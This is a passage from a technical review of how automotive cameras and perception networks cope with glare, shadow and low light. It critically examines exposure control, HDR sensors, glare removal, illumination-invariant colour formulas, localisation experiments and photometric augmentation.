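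Any such controller reacts only after the light has changed. To avoid flicker, Onzon and colleagues apply a tenth of each correction, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even if the network's corrections were always right, a tenfold error would take 17 frames to shrink below a factor of 1.5. That is over half a second at 30 frames per second, or about 16 metres of travel at 100 km/h, during which the image is white or nearly black.

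A long exposure blurs moving objects, while a high gain amplifies noise. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, trained a controller that sets both exposure time and gain, using a simulator that includes blur and noise. At realistic levels of blur and noise, it scored an mAP of 0.325, against 0.318 for the best alternative. With four times the blur, it scored 0.303 against 0.271. They optimised the lens, sensor and camera position at the same time, so better exposure control accounts for only part of the improvement.

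### Several exposures and split pixels

No single exposure can capture both the dark interior of a tunnel and the daylight outside. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) gives the dynamic range of a conventional sensor as 60 to 70 dB in one capture, and that of a typical outdoor scene as 120 dB. High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors cover a wider range by merging several exposures, ignoring any that are saturated at a given pixel. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), for example, simulated exposures of 12, 0.12 and 0.012 milliseconds. The longest is 1,000 times the shortest, which adds 60 dB to the range of a single exposure.

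Objects move between exposures taken one after another. A car crossing at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, and the merged image can show it with a double or broken edge. Some sensors therefore split each pixel into two parts that record different brightness ranges. Splitting the pixels reduces the delay between the exposures, but Onzon and colleagues (2021) warn that it leaves less area for collecting light, lowers the resolution and raises the price. They also note that motion artefacts remain whenever the exposures differ in length.

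Merging can also add noise. Suppose a pixel saturates at 10,000 electrons in the long exposure. Just above that brightness, the merged image uses an exposure 100 times shorter, which collects only 100 electrons. Since random fluctuations grow with the square root of the count, the relative uncertainty jumps from 1% to 10%. This creates a grainy band at that brightness, often in the sky or on a sunlit wall.

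The image processor normally merges the exposures into one picture before the detector receives them. Onzon and colleagues (2024) instead fed the exposures to the detector separately, and it weighted them differently at each place in the image. At a tunnel exit, it gave more weight to the shortest exposure outside the tunnel and to the longer ones inside. On driving scenes with strong contrast, its mAP was 2.7 points higher than with conventional merging.

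HDR capture addresses saturation but not veiling glare, which is present in every exposure and remains after the exposures are merged. When the camera faces the sun with large shaded objects in view, the scene can also require a dynamic range of 180 dB, more than the 120 to 140 dB that the 2024 paper gives for automotive HDR sensors.

A newer design, the modulo sensor, tries to avoid taking several pictures. It resets a pixel to zero when it fills up and keeps counting. If a full pixel counts as 1, a brightness of 2.3 reads as 0.3, and software has to work out that two resets occurred. If it miscounts, a patch of the image becomes far too dark or too bright. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Monroy and Bacca, 2025) reports detection performance close to that with HDR images and well above that with saturated ones. *Autoregressive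 High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) tested a recovery method on KITTI, an existing collection of driving images, but it simulated the saturation, so the test can't show how a modulo sensor would perform in real sun.

*Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) gives each block of the image its own exposure time within a single shot, set by a small network of about 0.6 million parameters. This could leave visible borders between blocks, but according to the paper, its method avoids them.

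### Cameras with more colour bands

A camera with many narrow colour bands helps to distinguish a surface's material from the light falling on it, which a camera with three broad channels often can't do. HSI-Drive contains driving images from one such camera, which records 25 bands in red and near-infrared light. The filters share the sensor's pixels, so adding bands reduces spatial resolution.

In a laboratory, researchers can calculate reflectance by photographing a scene and a white tile under the same light, then dividing the first image by the second. A moving car can't do this, so HSI-Drive uses stored pictures of a tile taken in midday sun, as Basterretxea, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and Echanobe describe in *Challenges in Hyperspectral Imaging for Autonomous Driving*. These pictures cancel part of the colour of daylight but make every image from a dull morning too dark.

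The latest version therefore estimates the level of illumination from the image. It finds the most reflective surface, usually a road marking or a white vehicle, and compares its brightness with that of the stored tile. Suppose the tile had a brightness of 1,000 in full sun and a white marking now has a brightness of 200. The software estimates that the light is a fifth as strong and assigns asphalt with a brightness of 50 a reflectance of 50/200, or 0.25.

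A tail-light reading 800 would ruin this calculation because it produces its own light, so its brightness doesn't indicate how much light falls on the road. The asphalt would come out at 50/800, or 0.06. The software rejects lamps by their spectra, and in one example from a cloudy autumn morning it correctly rejected the cars' lights and chose a road marking. But Basterretxea and colleagues concede that it sometimes picks the sky, which isn't a surface lit like the road either. Choosing a bright sky would affect the whole image, making the rest of the scene look too dark.

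They compared this scaling with an older method that adjusts every pixel's spectrum to a common overall level. The older method reduces shadows but also removes brightness differences between materials. With scaling alone, the class-weighted IoU rose from 87.8 to 90.0, and the IoU for road markings rose from 85.3 to 90.0. The IoU for sky fell slightly, from 92.9 to 92.1.

Using both methods together gave 89.2. This is odd, because normalising each pixel should largely cancel out a single factor applied to the whole image. Some of the improvement may come from treating lamps separately, or from chance differences between training runs. The scores combine all lighting conditions, so they don't show how much of the gain relates to shadow or glare. A single factor also can't remove a shadow that covers only part of the road.

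### Subtracting the veil in software

If a veil of glare reaches the sensor without saturating the pixels, software can try to estimate the veil and subtract it. The lane marking and asphalt from the earlier example measure 0.70 and 0.50 under a veil of 0.40. Subtracting exactly 0.40 restores their contrast of 0.50. Subtracting 0.35 leaves a contrast of 0.40, while subtracting 0.55 turns the asphalt black and destroys any detail in it.

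*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* estimates the veil of stray light from a model of how a point of light spreads through the lens. The researchers photographed a small light source with several cameras and fitted one formula to all of them. Reversing the spread also requires the true brightness of the lamp causing the glare, which saturation hides. To infer it, the researchers assume that pixels that should be nearly black contain mostly stray light. The software finds the lamp brightness that would explain this stray light, inserts it into the saturated area and reverses the spread. The method needs enough dark areas, and it assumes that glare spreads the same way across the whole image, which Talvala and colleagues found to be untrue of their lenses.

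The paper compared this method with simpler filters, haze removal, deblurring and reflection removal. It tested five tasks in a laboratory model of a tunnel: object detection, object recognition, tracking, lane detection and depth estimation. For the tunnel tests, it treated the networks' own outputs under even lighting as the correct answers, so these scores measure consistency more than accuracy. The method generally did best at higher exposures, but its performance dropped at the very highest.

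On real night images from a vehicle, the method beat its best competitor by 5.15% in object detection, 18.16% in recognition and 1.03% in lane detection. The glare in these images comes from lamps, not a low sun.

| Processing | Objects detected | People detected | Lane points detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 | 316 |
| Proposed method | 17 | 3 | 388 |
| Wiener filter (simpler reversal of the spread) | 15 | 3 | 290 |
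| Deblurring | 15 | 3 | 290 |
| Haze removal, C2PNet | 16 | 2 | 313 |
| Haze removal, PFFNet | 14 | 2 | 193 |
| Unsharp masking | 14 | 2 | 313 |
| Reflection removal | 13 | 1 | 313 |
| Local Laplacian filter | 13 | 1 | 12 |

With five of the eight methods, the detector missed at least one person it had found in the unprocessed images. The proposed method's only additional detections were one bus and one street sign. The method raised average confidence from 60.5% to 70.7%, but the average counts a class with no detections as zero, so detecting the sign at 37.5% confidence accounts for 6 of the 10 points.

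Qian and colleagues explain that haze removal is poorly suited to lens glare because haze thickens with distance, whereas lens glare doesn't depend on how far away an object is. They model the recorded image as the clean image multiplied by a transmission map, plus a glare map, and trained a network to estimate both maps and reverse their effects. Because matching pairs of images with and without glare are scarce, they first trained an image generator to add realistic glare to clean images. They report better restoration than existing methods on two prototype lenses, but this does not establish that a vehicle's detector would benefit.

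*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied how the flashing lights of emergency vehicles affect detectors. In footage from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, several detectors recognised a car with over 90% confidence while its lights were off, but their confidence sometimes fell below 40% when the lights were on. The researchers then ran four flare-removal methods on night videos before passing them to two detectors, but the results were not very encouraging.

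| Flare removal | Average confidence, Faster R-CNN | Average confidence, YOLOv3 | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 | none |
| HTNN | 0.59 | 0.49 | 19 ms |
| Flare7K | 0.57 | 0.30 | 70 ms |
| Flare7K++ | 0.57 | 0.51 | 70 ms |
| ILFR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 167 ms |

Detection confidence improved in only one of the eight combinations, by 0.01. At 30 frames per second, the whole system has 33 milliseconds per image, so three of the methods are also too slow on the graphics card used. Feldman and colleagues built a faster filter that takes 5 milliseconds, but it didn't help either detector without retraining. Retraining on images with artificial flashing lights raised Faster R-CNN's confidence from 0.63 to 0.80, and adding the filter brought it to only 0.81. YOLOv3 gained more from the combination, rising from 0.50 to 0.71. These figures don't show whether false detections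 also increased.

### Filling in what the sensor lost

A restoration network fills a saturated region with whatever its training images make likely, and on a road the most likely content is more road. If a pedestrian is standing in the glare, the network can produce a sharp image of an empty lane. This is more dangerous than a white patch, which shows that information is missing. Onzon and colleagues reject invented HDR content for driving because detection and navigation have to measure the real world.

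Such an error barely changes the usual image-quality scores. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall covers about 0.1% of a 1280 × 720 image, so a restoration can erase the person and still match the clean picture almost everywhere. For training, *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) offers 29,750 pairs of clean and degraded driving images, including simulated glare, but the output of a network trained on such pairs is still a guess wherever the glare hides everything.

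Using the original image alongside the filtered one is safer. Feldman and colleagues run the unmodified detector on the original and the retrained detector on the filtered image, then combine the results, so that filtering can't remove an object detected in the original. This does not help with a pedestrian who was not visible in the original. For that case, before any restoration, the system should record which pixels are saturated. It should then treat that area as unknown, even if the restored image shows a clear road.

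## Normalising the image with a fixed formula

The fixed formulas that cancel the colour of daylight work on one pixel at a time. They can remove the edge of a shadow, but they also remove most of the difference between white paint and grey asphalt. Other formulas compare each pixel with its surroundings, which keeps the paint visible but usually keeps the shadow edge too.

### Cancelling the colour of daylight

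The formula that Maddern and colleagues proposed for road vehicles turns a colour image into a grey one whose values depend mainly on the surface material. Its derivation begins with the narrow-channel pixel equation from the first section, p = g · E · S, and treats daylight as the light of an ideal glowing body at temperature T. For such a body, a standard approximation named after the physicist Wilhelm Wien gives the spectrum

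E = k · λ⁻⁵ · exp(−c / (T · λ))

where λ is the wavelength and k and c are physical constants. Substituting this into the pixel equation and taking natural logarithms gives

log p = log g + log(k · λ⁻⁵ · S) − c / (T · λ)

The first term contains the intensity and angle of the light and is the same in all three channels. The second depends on the material and the channel's wavelength, but not on the light. The third contains the colour of the light, and it differs between channels only because λ does. A suitable combination of the three channels can therefore cancel the first and third terms:

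I = log G − α · log B − (1 − α) · log R

The weights are 1, −α and −(1 − α). They add up to zero, so log g disappears whatever the value of α. The colour terms add up to −(c/T) · (1/λ2 − α/λ1 − (1 − α)/λ3), where λ1, λ2 and λ3 are the wavelengths at which the blue, green and red channels respond most strongly. This is zero at every temperature if

1/λ2 = α/λ1 + (1 − α)/λ3

For peaks at 470, 540 and 620 nanometres, the three reciprocals are 0.002128, 0.001852 and 0.001613. Solving for α gives (0.001852 − 0.001613) / (0.002128 − 0.001613), or 0.464. The peaks come from the sensor's data sheet, so the method needs no training images. The conversion takes one line of code.

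Suppose a grey road has a linear value of 0.06 in every channel, and the grass beside it has 0.04 in red, 0.08 in green and 0.03 in blue. The three logarithms for the road are equal, so I = 0. For the grass, I = −2.53 + 1.63 + 1.73 = 0.83. The shadow from the first section then divides red by 10, green by 6.3 and blue by 3.4 on both surfaces. I becomes −0.04 for the road and 0.78 for the grass. Both have changed by less than 0.05, although the camera receives only a tenth of the red light.

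The small remainder arises because sunlit ground receives a mixture of sunlight and skylight. Corke, Paul and colleagues point out in *Dealing with Shadows*, an earlier study of a related method on a vehicle, that a mixture of two glowing-body spectra is not a glowing-body spectrum.

The formula assigns the same value to all greys, which is a problem on roads. If the lane marking and asphalt from the first section, at 0.30 and 0.10, were perfectly neutral in colour, both would have I = 0. Real paint and asphalt are slightly tinted, which may leave a faint contrast, but the invariant image alone is a poor input for finding white lane markings.

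### Twenty-four hours on one loop

Maddern and colleagues tested the formula with a modified Nissan Leaf that drove the same 670-metre loop once an hour for 24 hours. For each of 71 places along the loop, they used satellite and inertial positioning to select one image per hour from nearly the same viewpoint. They then measured how closely the images of each place matched.

They compared images using zero-mean normalised cross-correlation, which subtracts each image's average brightness and divides by its contrast before comparing the patterns. An overall change in brightness therefore doesn't affect the score. Between 07:00 and 20:00, the invariant images of a place were clearly more alike than the ordinary colour images, so the formula must have removed some of the changing shadow patterns or colour differences. At night, the ordinary images were more alike than the invariant ones.

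They also searched for the α that gave the best daytime match and found it was about 0.49, close to the 0.464 calculated from the data sheet. For this camera at least, the theoretical value was nearly as good as one fitted to the images.

*LAPS-II* (Maddern, Stewart and Newman, 2014) used the invariant images to find the car's position. A survey vehicle first scanned the route with a laser and stored a cloud of 3D points, each with its value in the invariant image. The car to be located had only cameras. Starting from a guessed position, the software calculated where each stored point should appear in the camera image, compared the stored and observed values, and adjusted the guess until they matched as closely as possible.

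The test consisted of 48 loops, two per hour, for a total of 32 kilometres. In daylight, with a map made at midday, the average error was below 0.4 metres along each axis and below 1.8 degrees about each axis. An error of 0.4 metres in both horizontal directions would put the car's estimated position 0.57 metres from its true position. The reported errors are averages, but staying in lane depends more on the occasional large error.

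It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from the formula. Ordinary grey images sometimes gave position errors just as small, while the invariant images gave significantly smaller orientation errors. The modest difference is partly explained by the matching method, which uses normalised information distance, a measure of how well one set of values predicts the other. If a change of light turns every 0.2 into 0.4 and every 0.5 into 0.7, the match is still perfect. Grey images can therefore tolerate much of the lighting change, but not a new shadow across part of the scene.

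The cameras were on the roof and faced sideways. They were well placed to record how buildings and trees looked as the light changed, but the experiment doesn't show how a forward-facing camera would perform when the vehicle drives into a low sun.

### When the vehicle loses its position

In the best-known result for the formula, it cut the chance of driving 100 metres without a position fix from 40% to 5%. Maddern and colleagues report this result, but it comes from a separate experiment by McManus, Churchill and colleagues in *Shady Dealings*. McManus's team drove around a science park near Oxford 15 times, choosing difficult lighting, and tried to locate the car in each drive using maps from the other 14.

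The system calculated the car's position by matching points in the live image to points in stored images. It ran two copies of this process in parallel, one on ordinary greyscale images and one on invariant images. It used the greyscale result whenever there was one, and the invariant result otherwise. Between position fixes, it estimated the car's movement from one camera frame to the next, so errors could accumulate.

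Once the grey system had lost its position, it had close to a 40% chance of travelling about 100 metres before finding it again. Running the invariant images alongside reduced that chance to 5%. Failures were fairly rare in both cases. The share of frames with a successful fix rose from 92.2% to 94.7%, which removed about a third of the failures. The invariant images helped most in long gaps. In one pairing of drives, the grey images gave no fix for 90 metres, while the invariant images worked along almost the whole stretch.

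The combined system achieved more fixes in all 15 drives, as expected, because it used the invariant images only after the grey ones had failed. The satellite receiver drifted by metres, so it could not provide a reliable outside measurement of position. McManus and colleagues instead counted a fix as successful if it agreed with the movement calculated from the camera. This check catches sudden jumps better than small, steady errors.

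Preferring the grey images when both worked made sense because speeds estimated from the invariant images were noisier and slightly biased. The formula amplified noise on the road just ahead, leaving fewer usable points nearby and more in the distance, where a stereo camera measures depth less accurately. The formula's channel weights, 0.48 and 0.5065, add up to slightly less than 1, so a tenfold drop in intensity still shifts the result by about 0.03, which is negligible compared with the gap of 0.83 between road and grass in the example.

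### Street lamps and badly exposed pixels

The formula cancels only one family of light colours, and street lamps are outside it. If a lamp gives a grey road red, green and blue light in the proportions 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, the road has I = log 0.5 − 0.464 · log 0.05 = 0.70, close to the value of grass in daylight. The same road has a different value under white headlamps a few metres away. No choice of α can correct for all these lamps at once.

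In the 24-hour experiments, localisation with invariant images worked poorly at night under sodium and mercury street lamps, which emit much of their light in narrow bands. Ordinary grey images did better because the lamps stayed the same all night. Using grey images and a second map made at midnight, Maddern and colleagues achieved average errors below 0.5 metres and 2.8 degrees. To cover the full day, they therefore used an invariant map for daylight and a grey map for darkness, which means the vehicle must determine when to switch.

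Overexposure can give a surface the value of a different material. The pixel from the previous section should have values of 1.4 in red, 1.0 in green and 0.7 in blue, for which the formula gives about −0.01. If red is clipped at 1.0, the formula gives 0.17. If all three channels saturate, it gives exactly 0, which is also the value of grey road, so a detector that relied only on the invariant image could mistake a glaring white patch for asphalt.

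The formula is most useful in shadow, but its output is also noisiest there, because a logarithm magnifies small differences between small numbers. In an 8-bit image, a single step in green from 2 to 3 raises I by 0.41, half the gap between road and grass. Photon noise has a similar effect. A pixel that collects 36 photons in each channel has an uncertainty of about 17% per channel, which becomes 0.20 in I. With 10,000 photons per channel, the uncertainty in I is only 0.01.

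Corke and colleagues dealt with this by using only pixels whose three channels all lay between 10 and 245 on the 0 to 255 scale. This prevents the worst errors but leaves holes in the image, often along the boundary between bright sun and deep shade.

Image compression also damages the result. In *Lighting Invariant Urban Street Classification*, Upcroft, McManus and colleagues wanted to test the formula on CamVid, a public collection of driving video, but the compressed images became too noisy after conversion. Results on the KITTI dataset were noisy but usable, and they attribute the noise to the step that fills in the two missing colours at each pixel. The formula subtracts channels from one another, so any error that affects one channel more than the others appears directly in the output.

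### Why veiling glare defeats the formula

Veiling glare adds light to every channel, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into a term for the surface and a term for the glare. The table shows the road and grass with veiling glare of 0.20 added to each channel.

| Surface | I without glare | I with a veil of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Road in sun | 0 | 0 |
| Road in shade | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Grass in sun | 0.83 | 0.17 |
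| Grass in shade | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Glare shrinks the gap between road and grass in the sun from 0.83 to 0.17. In the shade the gap nearly vanishes, because the glare is many times stronger than the light from the surface. The formula also loses its resistance to shadow. The values for sunlit and shaded grass differ by less than 0.05 without glare, but with glare one value is more than five times the other. Changing α doesn't help, because glare shifts every surface's colour towards its own by an amount that depends on how dark the surface is.

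The sensor can cause the same kind of error without glare. Many sensors output a small positive value in complete darkness, and software has to subtract it. An uncorrected offset of 0.005 lowers the value of the shaded grass from 0.78 to 0.47. Corke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their camera for such offsets.

Software therefore has to subtract any veiling glare before taking the logarithms. Most of the glare-removal methods in the previous section performed poorly, so there is little reason to rely on the formula when the sun is low.

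### Finding the direction of the lighting change

Before Maddern and colleagues calculated α from the data sheet, researchers looked for the effect of daylight in the images themselves. The logarithms of a pixel's colour ratios, R/G and B/G, give a point on a plane. When the colour temperature of the light changes, the point moves along a nearly straight line, and the lines for different materials run parallel. Projecting every point onto an axis at right angles to these lines removes the movement and leaves one number per pixel.

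Maddern's formula is a projection of this kind, as becomes clear when it is written as

I = −α · log(B/G) − (1 − α) · log(R/G)

Here α fixes the direction in advance, whereas the older approach requires measuring it, usually by photographing a colour chart under several kinds of daylight. *Interactive Illumination Invariance* (2016) uses one sample from a lit area and one from a shadow. The line between these two points gives the direction of the lighting change, and the projection axis is perpendicular to it.

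*Intrinsic Images by Entropy Minimization* (Finlayson, Drew and Lu, 2004) showed how to find the projection direction from a single image of unknown origin by minimising entropy. Entropy measures how widely values spread over a histogram. It is the sum of −p · log₂ p over the bins, where p is the share of pixels in a bin. Suppose an image contains equal amounts of two materials, each half in sun and half in shadow. The correct projection puts the sunlit and shaded pixels of each material in the same bin, so the pixels fill two bins and the entropy is 1 bit. A wrong projection spreads them evenly over four bins, which raises the entropy to 2 bits.

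The method tries every angle from 1 to 180 degrees and keeps the one whose projection has the lowest entropy. Finlayson and colleagues first smooth the image to reduce noise, then ignore the most extreme tenth of the projected values. They also divide each colour channel by the geometric mean of all three instead of by green, because any single channel may have very small values in some parts of a scene.

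They tested the method on a camera whose angle had been measured as 158.5 degrees with a colour chart. From this camera's photographs, the method found angles between 147 and 161 degrees. The colour shift that remains after projection is proportional to the sine of the error, so the largest error, 11.5 degrees, leaves about a fifth of the shadow's original colour shift. They also report good shadow removal on photographs from another camera, which was uncalibrated, but these results are examples to judge by eye and do not test how well a network recognises objects.

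The angle with the lowest entropy can also be the wrong one. If a scene has two materials and no shadow, projecting along the line between their two points puts both in one bin. The entropy is then zero, but the image no longer distinguishes the materials. The angle depends mainly on the camera, so for a vehicle it is safer to find it once from many suitable images than to search again in every frame.

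Corke and colleagues did roughly this. They marked an area of road that was partly in shadow and found the angle at which its values varied least, which was about 2.3 radians on many images. Theory predicted 2.73, about 25 degrees more. Their camera's colour filters overlapped considerably, so they also mixed the channels slightly to separate them better. Maddern and colleagues found only a small error in α, but this larger difference suggests that the data sheet can't be trusted for every camera.

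They then compared images from five places where changing tree shadows had repeatedly confused the vehicle's localisation system. After the projection, images of the same place matched better, and the system could tell the places apart more reliably. This is direct evidence about shadow, but it comes from only five places, all chosen because shadows had caused trouble there. Some shadows also remained after the projection, which doesn't cancel the colour of light reflected from a coloured wall onto the shaded ground next to it.

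*On the Removal of Shadows From Images*, by Finlayson, Hordley and colleagues, extends the grey result to two colour dimensions and then to a full-colour picture without shadows. In the 2004 version, the software looks for edges that are strong in the original but weak in the invariant image. It treats these as shadow edges, fills in the brightness changes around them from neighbouring pixels, and reconstructs the picture. On a road, the software could erase a white line on grey asphalt as if it were a shadow, because the line also has a strong edge in the original and a weak one in the invariant image.

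*Learning Matchable Image Transformations for Long-term Metric Visual Localization* (2019) keeps the fixed combination of logarithms but uses a network to choose its three weights for each pair of images, rather than deriving them from the camera's properties. The network is trained to maximise the number of matching points between the two images.

### Comparing each pixel with its surroundings

White paint remains visible if the formula compares brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of colours within a single pixel. The simplest such comparison is a difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a more strongly blurred copy of the image from a slightly blurred one. Areas of even brightness become zero, while edges and small details remain.

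What cancels depends on whether the software takes logarithms first. The table compares the lane marking and asphalt at 0.30 and 0.10.

| Comparison | Ordinary light | Half the light | Veil of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of linear values | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Difference of logarithms | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.34 |
| Order of brightness | marking brighter | marking brighter | marking brighter |

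Subtracting linear pixel values cancels veiling glare that is even across the neighbourhood, but not a change in light intensity. Subtracting logarithms does the reverse. A difference of Gaussians on the linear image is therefore one of the few fixed formulas with some resistance to veiling glare, provided that no pixel is saturated. It doesn't remove the noise from the extra light. If a full pixel holds 10,000 electrons, the difference between road marking and asphalt is about 32 times the noise without the glare and 18 times with it. The tone curve applied to a finished picture also reduces the formula's resistance to glare.

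Adaptive histogram equalisation uses only how pixels rank by brightness within each part of the image. It divides the image into tiles and replaces each pixel's value with the share of pixels in its tile that are darker, so a pixel brighter than 90% of its tile gets the value 0.9. Halving the light or adding an even veil of glare doesn't change the ranking, so the output stays the same apart from noise and rounding.

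In a tile of plain asphalt, where all the pixels are nearly equal, equalisation stretches their noise across the full range from black to white. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) therefore caps the height of the histogram's bins and spreads the excess over the others, which limits how much small differences are amplified. It also blends the results of neighbouring tiles so that their borders don't show. The cap reduces noise but also weakens the correction for glare, because strong glare squeezes the whole tile into a few brightness levels that need a lot of stretching.

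Retinex, which Edwin Land and John McCann developed as a theory of human vision, is meant to separate illumination from surface reflectance. Many versions assume that illumination varies smoothly and estimate it by blurring the image. Dividing the original by the blurred copy, or subtracting the logarithm of the copy from that of the original, gives an estimate of reflectance. This works well for light that fades gradually along a tunnel wall.

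Dividing each pixel by a blurred copy of the image works badly at a sharp shadow edge. For example, asphalt might have a green value of 0.10 in the sun and 0.016 in shadow. Far from the edge, the blurred copy matches the asphalt on each side, so both sides come out as 1. Right at the edge, the blurred value is about 0.058 on both sides, so the sunlit asphalt becomes 1.7 and the shaded asphalt 0.3. The two still differ by a factor of about six, and the edge now has a bright band on its sunlit side and a dark band on its shaded side.

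In *Laplacian of Logarithm as Illuminant-Invariant Input Space*, Funt and Zhu propose feeding a similar comparison directly to a neural network. For each colour channel, software takes the logarithm of the image, then at each pixel adds the values of the four nearest neighbours and subtracts four times the central value. If the light is the same at all five pixels, its contribution cancels. The power-law part of the camera's tone curve only multiplies the result by a constant, so the method can work on finished pictures as well as linear ones. The result keeps three colour channels, and the original image can in principle be reconstructed from it, except for one unknown constant per channel.

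They trained separate image classifiers on ordinary pictures and on the converted ones. One test used ImageNet pictures with each colour channel multiplied by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, either evenly or with a gradual change across the picture. Another used a public collection of 2,700 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene with flash and in the existing light. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

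| Training pictures | Test pictures | Ordinary colour | Laplacian of logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Original | Recoloured | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| Recoloured | Original | 68.9 | 74.9 |
| Recoloured | Recoloured | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| Flash | Flash | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| Flash | Existing light | 67.7 | 73.7 |
| Existing light | Existing light | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Existing light | Flash | 68.5 | 74.5 |

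The near-perfect result on recoloured pictures is unsurprising, because recolouring multiplies the channels, which is exactly the change the formula cancels. The ordinary-colour network trained on recoloured pictures did worse on original pictures than on recoloured ones, although the original colours lie in the middle of its training range. This odd result makes it doubtful that the network was trained as well as it could have been.

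The flash photographs are a harder test because shadows and highlights move or disappear. When the light changed, the ordinary network lost 7.7 to 9.6 points, while the network using converted pictures lost 1.7 to 3.5. That is a substantial improvement, but the task was to identify what a photograph shows, and the light was a camera flash. Neither test covered road shadows, glare or night driving.

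Funt and Zhu argue that shadow edges do little harm because they are softer than the edges between colours, and support this with brightness profiles from one photograph. On a road, a shadow's soft edge is roughly 1 centimetre wide for every metre between the object and the ground, because the sun is about half a degree wide in the sky. A tall pole can cast a fairly soft edge, but the shadow of a railing a metre away is almost as sharp as a painted line. A shadow edge can also be stronger than the edge of a marking. The example shadow changes the logarithm of green by 1.85, while the marking and asphalt differ by 1.10. The striped railing shadows that misled lane detectors in LanEvil++ would therefore remain after this conversion.

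### What the shadow-erosion pipeline measured

*Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications* (Sabry, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) presents SENA, a more recent method that combines several of these ideas and returns a full-colour image. It needs no camera-specific α and no search for an angle.

SENA first undoes the picture's tone curve and marks as shadow every pixel darker than the image's average brightness and below a fixed limit. It then applies a Laplacian to the brightness channel, stretches the contrast of the result, and uses it to brighten the marked pixels. A separate step adjusts their colour. The whole process takes 25 milliseconds for a 640 × 480 image on a laptop processor.

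Because the mask depends on darkness, the method can also brighten and recolour dark objects that aren't in shadow, such as a black car in full sun. A detector might tolerate this, but Sabry and colleagues did not test it separately.

Most of their evaluation compared SENA with CLAHE using six measures of image quality that do not need a shadow-free picture of the same scene for comparison. BRISQUE and NIQE estimate how natural a picture looks, PIQE detects blocks, blur and noise, and the other three describe brightness, contrast and amount of detail. The table gives the results for 30 sunny images with strong shadows.

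| Measure | Better if | CLAHE | SENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | lower | 42.7 | 78.3 |
| NIQE | lower | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| PIQE | lower | 17.7 | 12.0 |
| Average brightness | higher | 140.7 | 195.5 |
| Standard deviation (contrast) | higher | 51.7 | 21.7 |
| Entropy (detail) | higher | 7.4 | 5.9 |

SENA scores better on three measures and worse on three. Averaged over all eight image collections, it scores better on four, which is the result the paper emphasises. But the measures don't show whether a shadow has gone. An image can get brighter by becoming pale, and the large loss of contrast suggests that this is partly what happened. One of the night results is also hard to interpret, because its entropy of 12.4 exceeds 8 bits, the maximum for an 8-bit brightness channel.

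Sabry and colleagues ran one perception test. They trained a network called YOLOP to mark the drivable part of the road, using 990 images divided between training, validation and testing. The mIoU was 0.550 without preprocessing, 0.501 with CLAHE and 0.560 with SENA. SENA's gain of 0.010 could easily be due to chance with so few images, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to check this.

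Fewer than 20 of the 990 images showed daytime scenes, so the perception test measured performance in darkness. The method's name refers to daytime shadow, but the paper reports only image-quality scores and a few example pictures for that problem. It does not measure whether the method helps a network find the road in daytime shadow.

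## Training the network to ignore lighting

A network can learn to ignore lighting from examples in which the light changes but the correct answer stays the same. Ordinary training adjusts a network f to minimise the average loss L(f(x), y), which measures how far the output f(x) for image x is from the correct answer y. The simplest way to add robustness is to alter the labelled images a team already has. Other methods need a model of the scene, a second image of the same place, a set of images from the new lighting condition, or a network that others have trained on a very large number of images.

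### Random changes of brightness and colour

Photometric augmentation randomly alters each training image but keeps its label. Training minimises the average of L(f(t(x)), y), where x is the image, t the random change, f the network, y the label and L the loss. *OVSegDT* (2025), a study of indoor robot navigation, gives typical settings, although it uses them to test a network rather than train one. Brightness and contrast are multiplied by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, saturation is multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, and hue is shifted by up to 0.1 in either direction.

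Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 0.30 in an image and the asphalt 0.10. Multiplying the whole image by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 puts the marking anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45 and the asphalt anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. A value of 0.15 can then belong to either, so the network can't identify paint by its brightness alone. The marking is three times as bright as the asphalt in every copy, and the network learns to rely on that ratio.

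A cast shadow produces a similar brightness ratio on unpainted asphalt. In the earlier example, the asphalt's green-channel value is 0.10 in the sun and 0.016 in shadow, so a sunlit stripe between the shadows of two railing bars is 6.3 times as bright as the asphalt around it. Multiplying the whole image by a single factor can't create such an edge within the asphalt, so the network gets no examples showing that it should ignore the edge. Random brightness changes may even make the problem worse by teaching the network to rely on local ratios.

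Glare has the opposite effect on the ratio. The earlier veil of 0.40 lowers it from 3 to 1.4. Multiplying the image never produces this. Random contrast comes closer, because it mixes each pixel x with the average m of the image:

new value = c · x + (1 − c) · m

With c = 0.5 and m = 0.20, the marking becomes 0.25 and the asphalt 0.15, a ratio of 1.7. The second term adds the same small amount of light everywhere, but real glare is strongest near its source and can saturate the pixels there.

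The random change must also leave the label correct. On a scale where 1 is the full colour circle, a hue shift of 0.1 is 36 degrees, enough to turn a red traffic light amber.

In LanEvil++, Zhang and colleagues tested five standard training methods on two lane detectors. One method randomly changed hue, saturation and brightness. The others blended images, blanked out patches, pasted in patches, or trained the detectors on pixel changes designed to cause errors. Each method improved accuracy by less than 1.5%, and the average improvement was 1.24%. The disturbances had lowered the two detectors' accuracy by 5.3 and 4.4 points.

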